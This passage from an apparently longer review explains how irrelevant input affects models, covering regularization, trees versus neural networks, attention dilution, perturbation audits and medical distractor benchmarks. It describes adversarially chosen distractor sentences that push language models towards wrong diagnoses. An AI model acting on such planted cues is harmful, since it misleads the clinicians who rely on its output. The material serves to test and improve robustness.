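*Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance* (Ng, 2004) describes a related problem for support vector machines, which classify cases by finding the widest gap between two groups. Irrelevant columns spread the points further apart without widening the gap, and accuracy on new cases depends on the gap's size relative to that spread.

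Unlike regression, the nearest-neighbour method can produce an effect very similar to dilution in human judgment. As irrelevant columns are added, the patients it selects become closer to a random sample of the database, so the share of them with the disease approaches the share among all patients. Even a patient with a strongly abnormal test then gets an estimate close to that overall share. If the method uses only one neighbour, the estimate varies erratically instead.

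### Dropping columns and penalising weights

The simplest remedy is to leave columns out. Sudjianto and Burakov calculate when replacing a full set of columns with a smaller set fixed in advance lowers the expected error. With 100 past cases, cutting 50 columns to 5 lowers it as long as the real information in the discarded columns amounts to less than 92% of the noise variance. With 1,000 cases, the limit is about 5%. A developer with little data may therefore reduce error by deleting columns that matter a little, but should usually keep them when data is plentiful.

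Using the same data to choose the columns is riskier. If a developer tests 1,000 useless columns one by one at the usual 5% significance level, about 50 will pass by chance. Testing columns individually also discards those that matter only in combination, like the horizontal and vertical positions in Guyon and Elisseeff's four clusters.

Many developers instead keep every column and penalise large weights during fitting. An L1 penalty grows with the sum of the weights' absolute sizes, and an L2 penalty with the sum of their squares. Under L1, each extra unit of weight adds the same penalty however small the weight is, so a column that improves the fit by less than this gets a weight of exactly zero. A tiny weight adds almost no penalty under L2, so useless columns keep small weights, and a thousand small weights can add up to a large error.

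Ng proved that if a logistic regression rule using only a few columns predicts well, the number of training cases needed with L1 regularization grows only with the logarithm of the number of irrelevant columns. With L2 regularization, the number of cases needed grows at least in direct proportion to the number of irrelevant columns for some problems, including very easy ones in which a single column determines the answer. Going from 10 irrelevant columns to 1,000 multiplies their number by 100 but the logarithm of that number by only 3.

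Ng also ran both methods on artificial data with 100 training cases and up to 1,000 columns, only one of which was relevant. The L1 model's error stayed low throughout, while the L2 model's error rose quickly towards 50%, the error rate of random guessing. L1 also did better when three columns mattered, and when every column mattered but most had very little effect.

The L2 penalty can cause a kind of dilution. The best penalty gets heavier as a table gains useless columns, and a heavier penalty also shrinks the weights of the useful columns. Every patient's prediction then moves towards the average. This is a reasonable response to having too little data, but a patient with strong evidence still gets a weaker prediction because of columns that have nothing to do with the disease.

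L1's advantage depends on only a few columns mattering much, and when two useful columns are nearly identical, it may keep either one by chance. Neither penalty removes a shortcut such as the metal token on the X-rays, because the token does predict the label in the training data.

### Why trees coped better than neural networks

Ng traced the difference between the two penalties to the effect of rotating the data. In a table with one column for age and another for blood pressure, a rotation replaces the columns with two mixtures of age and blood pressure that together contain the same information. L2 logistic regression and standard neural networks make the same predictions from the mixtures as from the original columns, so they cannot benefit from age having its own column. They have to learn from the data which of countless possible mixtures matter, and every irrelevant column adds more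 mixtures to rule out.

A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to single columns, such as whether the patient is over 65. At each step it uses the test that best separates the cases, which is seldom a test on a useless column. Further down the tree, where few cases remain, a useless column sometimes separates them best by chance, but tools usually average or add up hundreds of trees, which cancels much of the effect of these chance splits.

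Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux tested this explanation in *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), using 45 datasets, most of them with about 10,000 training cases. Tree-based models beat neural networks overall. Deleting the less important half of the columns barely changed the trees' accuracy, and trees trained on only the deleted columns did badly, so most of those columns were uninformative. Deleting such columns narrowed the gap between trees and simple neural networks, and adding columns of random numbers widened it.

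The researchers then rotated the datasets at random. Simple networks performed the same as before, but the trees lost so much accuracy that they fell behind the networks. This is good evidence that trees owe much of their advantage to treating columns separately. Grinsztajn and colleagues found that the networks also struggled to learn patterns with abrupt jumps, so uninformative columns explain only part of the trees' advantage.

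TabPFN, a newer model for tables, is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. Its developers trained it in advance on many artificial tables. It takes a whole training table as input and predicts new rows without refitting. The original paper, *TabPFN* (2022), added useless columns by copying real ones and shuffling their values between rows. TabPFN and simple neural networks coped with these columns less well than LightGBM, a popular tree-based program. As a remedy, the paper suggested putting more useless columns in the artificial tables.

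*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) compares TabPFN with XGBoost, another tree-based program, on 49 datasets. TabPFN's average score was 0.854 and XGBoost's was 0.828. With noise added to the data, the scores were 0.845 and 0.821. Each model lost less than 0.01, so XGBoost showed no clear advantage in robustness. *Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* (2026) argues that accuracy alone is too weak a test for industrial use, and that engineers should also check whether a model's internal signals consistently favour the informative columns.

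Advance training should help most when data is scarce, since a model already trained on many tables with useless columns has less to learn from the new one. The results in *TabICLv2* (2026) fit this expectation. With only 16 training cases per dataset, two recent models trained this way had average ranks (1 is best) of 4.0 and 4.1 on classification tasks, compared with 6.6 for XGBoost. But Extra Trees, an older method that averages partly random decision trees, came close at 4.5.

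### How attention spreads out

A language model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and combines information from them through a mechanism called attention. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024), in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, set out the calculation. The model computes a list of numbers called a key for each token, and another list called a query for the position it is working on. Multiplying the query and a key number by number and adding up the products gives that token's score, which is high when the two match. A function called softmax then converts the scores into attention weights that add up to 1:

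weight of a token = exp(its score) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all tokens

The result is a weighted average of a third set of numbers, the tokens' values. The model does many of these calculations in parallel, in units called heads, and repeats the process in dozens of layers.

Since attention is an averaging step, irrelevant tokens get some weight even when their scores are low. Suppose one relevant token scores 5 and every filler token scores 0. Exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1, so with 10 fillers the relevant token gets a weight of 148 ÷ 158, or 0.94. The weight falls to 0.60 with 100 fillers and to 0.13 with 1,000. If the fillers' values are neutral, the head's output moves towards neutral as the text gets longer, much as an averaging judge's estimate does.

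Veličković and colleagues proved that, in any transformer of the usual kind, every token's attention weight shrinks towards zero as the text grows without end. A finite vocabulary keeps the attention scores within fixed limits. If the gap between the highest and lowest score is at most δ, no token's weight can exceed exp(δ) divided by the number of tokens.

The proof does not establish how long the input must be before the problem appears. Veličković and colleagues measured the gap δ while two of Google's Gemma models processed about 4,000 tokens of computer code. The average across heads in the smaller model was 5.7, and a head with that gap could put at most about 7% of its attention weight on any one token. The widest gap in that model was 14.8, which is large enough for a head to put over 99% of its weight on one token.

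Trained models can avoid the collapse in the worked example, where the relevant token's score stays at 5, because training adjusts the scores. A score of 9.6 would restore the weight of 0.94 among 1,000 fillers. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) shows that the required gap between the relevant token's score and the fillers' scores grows only with the logarithm of the text's length, so a text 100 times as long needs a gap 4.6 points wider. Later layers can also amplify a weak signal, and other attention heads may attend to the same fact.

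Training does not guarantee wide enough gaps for texts longer than any in the training data. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its attention focused sharply on the right item at those sizes but spread out as they repeatedly doubled the size of the set.

Engineers can counter this by multiplying the scores by a factor that grows with the text's length, or by replacing softmax with a function that gives low-scoring tokens a weight of exactly zero. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026) also describes methods that divide the text into blocks and select the relevant ones before attending to individual tokens.

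### Measuring the spread in a trained model

In *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to find the one document among 256 that answers a question, then gave it up to 10,000 documents, or about a million tokens. The model found the right document 96% of the time among 500 documents and 0.2% of the time among 10,000.

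The researchers split the output of one important layer into the part that came from the right document and the part that came from all the others. The right document's share fell from 0.91 with 500 documents to 0.19 with 2,500 and 0.01 with 10,000. A blend of wrong documents replaced it, while the output's overall size shrank by only about a third. A later layer would therefore have received a signal of fairly normal strength with the wrong content.

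Two interventions support this diagnosis. Scaling the scores with the logarithm of the number of documents raised the success rate with 10,000 documents from 0.2% to about 17%, and keeping only the 256 most promising documents after the early layers raised it to 18.8%. Even with scaling, the right document received only about 2% of the layer's attention, so the fix was partial.

These figures exaggerate the harm that irrelevant text does. Gollapudi and colleagues filled the collection with documents that resembled the right answers, which made the task harder for any method. A conventional search model, which compares the question with each document separately and so has no attention to spread across them, fell from 95.5% to 20.2% on the same test. Google's Gemini-3-flash fell from 95.0% to 16.2%. The two declines are so close that these similar documents may account for most of Gemini's.

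Spreading attention is also a poor explanation for errors in short texts. In the worked example, adding 10 fillers to the existing 100 lowers the relevant token's weight only from 0.60 to 0.57. Cahoon and colleagues' results with stripped patient charts suggest that volume alone does little harm at that length. If one irrelevant sentence changes the answer to a one-paragraph medical case, the sentence's content is a more likely cause than the length it adds.

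### Attention to a single misleading sentence

In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) compared a model's attention when it answered correctly and when it did not. The questions were simple arithmetic with irrelevant information added. One question about owning a cat and a dog also gave the probability that the animals had certain weights. The model gave the distractor much more attention when it answered incorrectly. This is a correlation in a single small model, and a question that is confusing for other reasons could cause both the extra attention and the error.

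*EXCISE* (Hong, Son and colleagues, 2026) added sentences to medical exam questions, each written to suggest a particular wrong answer. In one added sentence, the patient's aunt mentioned that her parrot had teardrop-shaped feathers, and a model changed its answer from smudge cells, which was correct, to teardrop cells. Across nine models, the suggested wrong answers became 2.4 to 3.6 times as common. The added sentences therefore shifted answers in a predictable direction, as overweighting would, rather than scattering them.

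Hong and colleagues then prevented all later tokens from attending to the added sentence. The average accuracy of four models rose from 41% to 64%, close to their accuracy on the original questions. When the added sentence pointed to the *correct* answer, accuracy with blocking was nearly the same, at 65%, as expected if blocking removes the sentence's influence.

Switching off the attention heads that earlier researchers had linked to distraction raised accuracy on questions with a misleading sentence to 59%. But when the sentence pointed to the correct answer instead, accuracy fell from 78.5% to 33%, because the altered models avoided whatever answer the sentence suggested. A test that used only misleading sentences would not have shown this drop.

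Hong and colleagues also built a method that finds the distractor without being given its location. It identifies the sentence that most affects the answer and blocks that sentence only if its representation inside the model is unusually different from that of the rest of the case. The method raised the accuracy of three models by 17 to 23 percentage points on questions with distractors and lowered it by about 2 points on ordinary questions. These experiments require access to a model's internals, so they cover fairly small open models and not the strongest commercial ones.

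### When a mention looks like evidence

The blocking experiments show how the detail about the parrot affects the answer, but not why the model gives it any weight. One possible reason is the text that language models learn from. People seldom write down facts for no purpose, and exam questions and published case reports contain few irrelevant details. A model that learns to predict such text could learn that the details mentioned usually matter. That rule would work for most of the training text but fail on a patient's chart full of copied notes and passing remarks. Psychologists have proposed a similar explanation for dilution in people, who may assume that an experimenter had a reason to mention the tennis.

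The explanation predicts that the content of an irrelevant passage should matter more than its length, and Lee and colleagues found that it did. The more closely the passage resembled the question, the less accurate the models were and the more reasoning they produced before answering. Longer passages did not lead to longer answers.

Hong and colleagues' measurements indicate that a distractor can mislead models even when they represent it as out of place. In 78% to 93% of the questions that models got wrong only after a distractor was added, the distractor was the sentence whose internal representation fitted the case least well. In the parrot example, the model described the parrot as a red herring in its written reasoning and then used it as a clue. Telling three models to ignore irrelevant information changed their accuracy by half a percentage point or less. A warning has sometimes removed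 dilution in people, so the comparison with human conversation holds only in part.

A simpler explanation, which requires no assumption about relevance, would also fit the parrot example. Language models tend to repeat words that have already appeared, and the distractor contains the word "teardrop", which is also in one of the answers, "teardrop cells". Testing distractors that imply an answer without sharing any words with it would help distinguish the two explanations.

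If this tendency comes from training, different training should weaken it. Lee and colleagues gave a small model practice questions with distractors and rewarded it for correct answers. Its average score on 11 benchmarks with closely related distractors rose from 24.6 to 31.5, and to 33.4 when they also rewarded it for identifying the useful passage. Training the model to imitate worked answers to such questions instead lowered the score to 16.7, which the researchers attribute to the model losing skills it already had.

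## How audits and tests detect sensitivity to irrelevant input

Hong and colleagues could find and block a distractor because they had access to the models' internals. A hospital that buys a decision-support tool rarely has that access, but it can usually change the tool's inputs and observe its outputs. A perturbation test compares the tool's output on an original case with its output on a copy altered in a way that should not matter.

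### One case, two versions

Suppose a hospital wants to know whether travel details affect a tool that assesses chest pain. The testers choose cases like those the tool will see in use, some with strong evidence of acute coronary syndrome and some with strong evidence against it. They then choose a travel detail that has no bearing on the diagnosis. This step is easy to get wrong because patients who arrive by ambulance may well be sicker than those who come by car, so the testers vary only which relative drove. They add one sentence about the driver to a copy of each case and change nothing else, because otherwise they could not tell which change caused a difference. They run both versions through the tool several times and compare the results.

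Auditors can compare a tool's outputs with and without irrelevant input even when nobody knows the correct diagnosis. Software engineers have used this idea, called metamorphic testing, since the late 1990s to check programs whose output is hard to verify. For example, the sine of 1.3 must equal the sine of π − 1.3, so a program that returns different values for the two has a fault, even if the tester doesn't know the correct value. In 2020 Ribeiro, Wu, Guestrin and Singh applied similar reasoning to language software in CheckList, a kit of behavioural tests. Its invariance tests make a change that should not affect the prediction, such as swapping one city for another in a message to an airline. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) extends this expectation to long irrelevant passages placed before a question.

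CheckList also includes tests in which the prediction *should* change in a known direction. A perturbation test needs some of these, because a tool that gives every patient the same risk estimate would pass any invariance test.

### Establishing that a change is irrelevant

Testers often ask experts whether a change matters. Ghosh, Sridhar and colleagues (2025), in *CLINIC*, had two healthcare professionals rate the items of a medical benchmark from 1 to 5, and the average rating was 3.9. The raters judged how well each item tested the intended quality, a broader question than whether a particular detail is irrelevant. In a pretest, testers ask more people the narrower question and set a pass mark in advance, as Tetlock and Boettger did with their 80% rule, but the raters may all share a mistaken belief.

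Testers can design cases in which an input is certain to be irrelevant, so they don't have to rely on opinion about which inputs matter. For example, they can generate artificial patients from a formula that gives one column a weight of zero. A statistical model trained on those patients should ignore that column, and the correct answer is known, as in the bead game. Zhang and colleagues used strings of random letters, which cannot contain evidence about an exam question. The drawback is that real records do not look like these artificial inputs.

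Input that a test treats as irrelevant can still be informative. In one of the tests in *CLINIC*, the input mentions a risk factor, such as a family history of a disease, and then denies it, and the model is supposed to answer as if the factor had never come up. But if the original case did not mention family history, the denial is weak evidence against the disease.

Tests that reword a text have a similar problem. *perturber* (2026), which describes a service that makes such edits automatically, used one language model to judge whether the edits preserved the meaning of questions put to other models. The judge may miss the same subtle differences that the tested models miss.

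### Counting changed answers

The simplest measures count answers before and after the change:

change in accuracy = share correct after − share correct before

answer shift rate = cases with a different answer ÷ all cases

negative flip rate = cases that go from correct to wrong ÷ all cases

Some researchers instead divide the negative flips by the number of cases that were correct before the change, which gives a higher figure. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026) do this in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 40 cases in which a patient's account conflicted with the clinical findings, and on a plainer version of each. Twenty-four answers were correct both times, 9 went from correct to wrong, 5 went from wrong to correct and 2 were wrong both times.

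GPT-5's accuracy fell 10 percentage points, from 82.5% to 72.5%, but at least 14 of its 40 answers (35%) changed. Nine answers went from right to wrong, which gives a negative flip rate of 22.5% of all 40 cases, or 27.3% of the 33 cases that GPT-5 first got right. The two rates differ more for a small model with extra medical training, which lost 14 of its 28 correct answers, or 50% of those answers but 35% of all cases.

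A count of flips also needs a significance test. If answers were as likely to change from right to wrong as from wrong to right, 14 changes would split 9 to 5 or more unevenly about 42% of the time. GPT-5's result alone is therefore weak evidence that the altered cases were harder for it.

### Measuring changes in scores

Counting answers misses any change that does not cross a threshold. If a tool recommends admission for every patient with a risk above 50%, a fall from 90% to 60% does not change its recommendation. When the tool gives a score, testers can use the score directly:

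mean change = average of (score after − score before)

mean absolute change = average of the size of that difference, ignoring its sign

The mean change detects a consistent shift in one direction, while the mean absolute change also detects shifts that cancel out. Counting changed answers can miss a consistent shift. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) had two language models decide whether biographies described professors or nurses, then swapped the gender of the person described. For the larger model, the swap changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than harmless rewording did. But changing a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, a small but consistent bias that rarely changed the answer because most biographies were far from the borderline.

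Neither average measures dilution specifically, since dilution means moving towards the starting estimate. A suitable index compares how far the evidence moves the tool's log-odds with and without the distractor:

dilution index = 1 − (log-odds with distractor − prior log-odds) ÷ (log-odds without distractor − prior log-odds)

Even prior odds have log-odds of zero. An estimate of 90% has log-odds of 2.20 and an estimate of 80% has log-odds of 1.39, so a fall from 90% to 80% gives an index of 1 − 1.39 ÷ 2.20, or about 0.37, which means that the distractor cancelled about 37% of the evidence's effect. An index of 0 means the estimate did not change, 1 means it returned to the prior, and a negative value means the distractor made it more extreme.

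The result depends on the prior. If the tool starts from a prior of 13%, the share of chest-pain patients in the Swedish study who had the syndrome, the same fall gives only about 0.20. The index is also unreliable when the evidence is weak, because the formula then divides by a number close to zero.

A single positive value does not prove dilution either, as the keen gardener example showed, so testers need patients on both sides of the prior. Dilution gives both groups a positive index, overweighting gives the two groups opposite signs, and instability gives mixed signs within each group.

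### Repeated runs and the noise floor

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same input can produce different answers. If a tool diagnoses a patient correctly on 90% of runs, two runs on the same record will produce one correct and one wrong answer 18% of the time. A tester who runs the record once with an irrelevant detail and once without it could easily mistake this random difference for an effect of the detail.

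Running each test more times reduces the error from chance variation but does not eliminate it in measures that ignore whether a change is positive or negative, because chance differences in opposite directions then add up instead of cancelling. Suppose a model answers a question correctly half the time, with or without a distractor. If testers run each version 20 times, the two observed success rates will still differ by 12.5 percentage points on average.

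Zhang and colleagues estimated the noise floor, the size of effect that chance alone would produce, and subtracted it. They collected 20 answers to each question without any added text, repeatedly drew two groups from those answers, and treated one group as if it came from the altered question. The average difference between the two groups was their estimate.

Random variation between runs can be small even when a model is very sensitive to wording. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that only 0.7% to 2.7% of results ever changed across identical runs of tasks involving software tools. Rewording the instructions changed results far more, and for one small Llama model the typical spread was about 58 times as large as between identical runs.

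A test of one particular detail needs a second comparison, with a harmless change of similar size. Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. When the researchers merely reworded one sentence, the model changed 14.1% of its answers, and the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. Without the second comparison, an auditor might well report the first result as gender bias.

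The researchers also re-examined an earlier study of 100 patient descriptions that had found two Llama models sensitive to gender and writing style. In 14 of 24 comparisons, the effect exceeded the variation between identical runs, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of rewording. The rewording used for comparison has to change about as much text as the edit being tested, because larger rewordings changed more answers. Answers about whether patients could look after themselves at home changed in 6% of cases when the rewording affected 5% of the text and in 14% when it affected 60%. To check that their method could detect a real effect, the researchers swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The models changed their answers in 87% and 96% of cases.

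A buyer should worry about the 14.1% for rewording as much as the 14.9% for gender, since rewording a sentence should not change a diagnosis either. The comparison suggests that the model is unstable rather than that it gives gender too much weight. It does not rule out a gender effect, because rewording may have changed the clinical meaning of some questions and made the baseline too high.

### Stable averages can hide unstable answers

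Zhang and colleagues placed about 10,000 tokens of invented words before questions from four benchmarks and tested eight models. On MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was unchanged to one decimal place. But its chance of answering an individual question correctly moved by an average of 4.3 percentage points above the noise floor. In the tenth of questions where the added words did most harm, that chance fell by an average of 19.7 points. The newer GPT-5.5 was steadier, with corresponding figures of 2.4 and 10.0 points. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Mistral Large 3 lost 3 points of accuracy overall, but its chance of answering correctly fell by an average of 53.2 points in the worst-affected tenth.

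*perturber* describes the same pattern with much smaller edits. Replacing words with others that people easily confuse with them changed around fifty of each model's answers on a science test but left its accuracy almost the same.

Testers cannot use the same list of vulnerable questions for every tool. Zhang and colleagues found almost no correlation between which questions invented words affected in one model and which they affected in another. Answers were somewhat more likely to change on questions that a model already answered inconsistently, but this inconsistency did not predict whether the answers would improve or get worse. Asking GPT-4.1 to reason step by step reduced its average change on MMLU-Pro from 4.3 to 1.3 points and the loss in the worst-affected tenth from 19.7 to 6.4 points.

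### An audit of psychiatric risk scores

Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, tested how irrelevant facts affect a model's score of a patient's risk of hospital admission. They invented 50 patients and described each with 15 features that they considered relevant, including age, diagnosis, a depression score and hours of sleep. They then added irrelevant facts, such as eye colour, favourite season and whether the patient liked chocolate, five at a time, up to a total of 50. Four models scored each patient's 11 versions five times under each of four prompts, for a total of 44,000 runs. One prompt was neutral, and the other three told the model to reason logically, to consider the human impact or to act as a clinical expert.

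For each version, the researchers averaged the five scores and calculated the absolute difference between this average and the average for the original 15 features. They then tested whether the difference grew as they added more facts.

The abstract reports a statistically significant effect "across all models and prompts", but the study's results contradict this. The distance grew significantly in only 10 of the 16 combinations of model and prompt at the ordinary 5% level, and in 8 at the stricter threshold the researchers set because they were testing many hypotheses. The 10 combinations included all four prompts for GPT-4o mini, three for Llama 3.3 70B, two for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and one for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

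Models with these null results may still have reacted to the irrelevant facts. The test compares versions with 5 to 50 added facts, so a model whose scores shifted after the first five and then stayed the same would show no growth. Panda and colleagues found that the first five facts produced the largest shift in every model, and concluded that models react most strongly when irrelevant information first appears.

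Chance could produce the same jump, because the original version's distance from itself is exactly zero, while random variation alone puts every other version above zero. With five runs of each version, that distance would average about half the standard deviation of scores between runs, even if the added facts had no effect. Panda and colleagues did not subtract a noise floor, which they could have estimated by running the original descriptions another five times.

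Growth with the number of facts is better evidence, since a constant amount of noise would not cause it. It is still not conclusive, because the abstract also reports that scores became more variable as facts were added, which would raise the noise floor.

An audit that measures only the size of a score change cannot show which kind of error occurred. For example, if an irrelevant detail moves two patients' scores from 80 and 20 to 70 and 30, the tool may be diluting the evidence. If both scores rise by 10, it may be overweighting the detail. If they rise or fall by 10 at random, it is unstable. The audit would record a change of 10 in all three cases.

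Some of the added facts may be relevant. They include exercise, relationship status, skipping breakfast and daily water intake, and the study describes no pretest or expert review of the list. Severely depressed people may well exercise less, and if so, lowering the score for a patient who exercises would be correct. The audit also cannot show which scores were more accurate, because invented patients have no outcomes. Its results support only the narrower claim that long lists of mostly trivial facts changed the scores of GPT-4o mini and, under most prompts, Llama.

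### Six clinical stress tests

Shen and colleagues tested seven models with a wider range of changes. They wrote 40 pairs of cases for each of six tests, and each pair had a plain version and a more realistic one. Only some of the changes in the table should affect the answer.

| Change | Example | Should the answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Extra detail | The patient mentions a television gala and a lost insurance card | Yes |
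| Everyday language | The patient worries about hair loss and mentions a sudden chest pain in passing | Yes |
| Conflicting account | The patient insists that his diabetes is under control but has blurred vision | Not always, since a patient's account is evidence |
| Emotional language | The patient is terrified and thinks he is dying | Usually, though a sense of doom can be a symptom |
| Scrambled order | The patient describes last night before two weeks ago | Yes, if all the dates survive |
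| Different demographics | A male engineer becomes a female cleaner | Only if sex and age do not affect the risk |

The seven models performed almost equally well on the cases without irrelevant detail, and five of them identified the most urgent problem in 39 of 40 cases. Adding irrelevant detail lowered the score for extracting clinical facts by 2.2% for GPT-5, 10.3% for DeepSeek and 60% for a compressed version of a Qwen model.

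These percentages depend on an index whose published scores don't match its published formula. Shen and colleagues multiply the share of key facts that a model found by the share of its stated facts that were correct, then divide by the base-10 logarithm of one plus the answer's length in tokens. Neither share can exceed 1, so even a perfect answer one token long would score 3.3. GPT-5's published score with irrelevant detail is 4.98. The researchers must have used a different scale or formula from the one they printed. The ranking of the models may still be sound, but nobody can recalculate it from the paper.

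The published sample cases raise further doubts about whether the changes were harmless. In the demographic pair, a 45-year-old engineer with ten minutes of crushing chest pain becomes a 68-year-old cleaner who mainly complains of itchy feet and mentions a little tightness in her chest. A model that responds differently to these two patients may be reacting to the symptoms rather than the demographics. In the emotional pair, only the emotional version includes the patient being unable to breathe, a symptom listed in the answer key. Differences like this could help explain why DeepSeek and Gemini 3 Pro scored higher on the emotional versions.

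Shen and colleagues also warn that a low flip rate can hide a serious loss of ability. The compressed Qwen model had the lowest flip rate when judging urgency, yet it extracted few facts from noisy cases. They conclude that its judgments were "absent, not stable". The warning is right in principle, but this example does not support it well. The flip rate counts only answers that were initially correct, and 38 of the model's 39 correct answers stayed correct. The model reliably picked the most urgent complaint but was poor at listing the details, which is a different task.

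### What attributions and explanations can reveal

Testing every detail separately takes many runs. Feature attribution methods instead divide credit for a single prediction among its inputs. For an image, the result can be a map of the most influential pixels, which may reveal that a pneumonia classifier relies on a metal token. The map cannot show whether that reliance is justified in the hospitals where doctors will use the classifier.

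Attributions can also fail to distinguish dilution from overweighting. The widely used Shapley method adds the inputs in every order and averages the change each one makes. Consider a tool that starts at 50%, gives 90% for a high troponin alone and 50% for a keen gardener alone, and averages these to 70% for both together. Gardening changes the estimate by 0 if it is added first and by −20 points if it is added second, so its attribution is −10. A different tool might treat gardening as a sign of good health and subtract 10 points in either order. Its attribution would also be −10, although only the first tool is diluting. Testers would again need a patient whose test results lower the estimate to tell the tools apart.

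Attributions can be unreliable. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou showed in 2019 that tiny changes to an image can greatly alter the map of influential pixels without changing the prediction. Yang and colleagues cite work by Méloux and others in which interpretation methods produced plausible explanations even for neural networks with random weights.

Auditors can also ask a language model to explain its answer. Panda and colleagues asked models how much each fact contributed to the risk score. The replies gave −0.2 each for liking vegetables and having a favourite sport, −0.5 for being bilingual and +0.5 for holding a driving licence, the last because it was a "potential barrier to accessing care". The sizes and even the signs varied between patients. An auditor can use such replies to choose which details to test, but the researchers could not verify that the stated numbers matched what had influenced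 the score. The prompt may also have encouraged the models to invent a contribution for every fact. An explanation that dismisses a detail is no more reliable. The model that called the parrot a red herring then used it as a clue.

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by editing that reasoning and checking whether the answer changes. *Enhancing Assessment of Self-Consistency in LLM Explanations using Perturbation Strength* (2026) compares these edits with edits to the question, and calculates how often the answer changes (the flip rate) separately for each strength of edit. If edits of different strengths were grouped together, a model might seem to depend more on the question because the researchers had changed it more drastically.

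### What regulators require

European and American regulators ask for evidence that tools work reliably, but their requirements are much more general than these tests. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires high-risk systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness and to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies. It does not set a maximum flip rate or mention irrelevant details. Article 9 requires providers to test their systems against metrics and thresholds defined beforehand, but largely lets providers choose those metrics and thresholds. The high-risk uses listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page include credit scoring, sorting job applications, scoring exams and safety components of products such as surgical robots.

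These duties do not yet apply. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dated 8 July, amended the Act partly because the technical standards were late. According to the timeline in the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the high-risk rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the Act lists directly, such as credit scoring. They will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, including many medical devices.

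Companies that follow an official standard will be presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. By October 2026, the standards bodies had published only one such standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, so developers still have none for testing robustness.

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including many that use AI. In January 2025 it published draft guidance on what manufacturers should submit about AI-enabled devices. The final version is on the FDA's "B-List" of documents it will publish if it has the resources. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final FDA guidance, explains how manufacturers can get planned changes to a device authorised in advance, provided they specify how they will test each change. A manufacturer could include a perturbation test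 in its change control plan and repeat it after every update, but FDA guidance is not binding. US law also exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

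## Experiments that add irrelevant material to medical cases

Many perturbation tests of language models use medical cases, partly because licensing exams supply many questions with agreed answers. Researchers have inserted jokes that mention a wrong diagnosis, typed patients' messages in capitals, attached old reports about other parts of the body and told models about the weather. The kind of error they found depended heavily on what they added or changed.

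### Sentences that suggest a wrong answer

*Medical large language models are easily distracted* (Vishwanath, Alyakin and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedDistractQA, a test built from MedQA, a set of questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. For each question, the researchers took a medical term from a randomly chosen wrong answer and had GPT-4o write an irrelevant sentence containing it. Some sentences use the term in a nonmedical sense, such as a remark that the patient's zodiac sign is Cancer. Others give a medical detail about a person or animal other than the patient, such as an aunt's fish that had a heart attack.

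The researchers tested 29 models. Accuracy fell by 2.2 to 17.8 percentage points with the non-medical remarks and by 1.3 to 17.9 points with the remarks about bystanders. The eight commercial models lost just under 4 points on average with either kind of remark, while the 18 general-purpose open models lost nearly 11. Models that scored higher on the original questions tended to lose less, and reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet lost the least.

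Overweighting is the most likely failure here, because each added sentence points to one particular wrong answer. In one question, a man with slurred speech smells of alcohol, and the added sentence says that a friend of his aunt carries candy because of her low blood sugar. GPT-4o wrongly diagnosed the man with low blood sugar and cited the candy as support. In another question, it described a joke about "single-stranded DNA" as a hint, which fits the suggestion that models learn from exam questions that every detail matters. The reasons a model gives may not be its real ones, but Hong and colleagues also found that wrong answers shifted towards the option the added sentence suggested.

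The size of the loss depends on how carefully the testers choose the irrelevant sentence. Hong and colleagues had a model write eight candidate sentences for each wrong option, then kept the one that drew a reference model furthest from the correct answer. Nine open models lost 19 to 32 points on the resulting questions, versus 7 to 13 points on MedDistractQA. Two doctoral students in epidemiology reviewed 100 of the harder questions, and neither thought any added sentence changed the correct answer. Because these sentences were selected to mislead, a chance remark in a real consultation would usually cause a smaller loss.

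Close decisions were the easiest to overturn. Hong and colleagues examined two models on questions that the models had answered correctly without the distractor. The added sentence switched the model to the suggested answer in 57% to 78% of cases where it had only slightly preferred the correct one, and in 10% to 25% of cases where its preference had been strongest. All nine models also scored 4 to 11 points lower when the sentence came at the end of the case than when it came at the start or in the middle.

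One of these experiments produced an effect close to dilution. The team took questions that contained a misleading sentence and added up to three more irrelevant remarks that shared no important words with any of the answers. The accuracy of three models rose by 3.6 to 6.9 points, fewer of their answers matched the misleading suggestion, and their attention to the misleading sentence fell by 22% to 32%. The extra remarks weakened the influence of the misleading sentence, as houseplants weakened the influence of study hours in the experiments on people, but here the answers improved because the misleading sentence was worthless.

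Vishwanath and colleagues conclude that language models lack clinicians' ability to filter out irrelevant information. Their experiment cannot support this comparison because they did not give the questions to any clinicians. A later study with a travel-related cue compares the two directly.

### Retrieval and medical training

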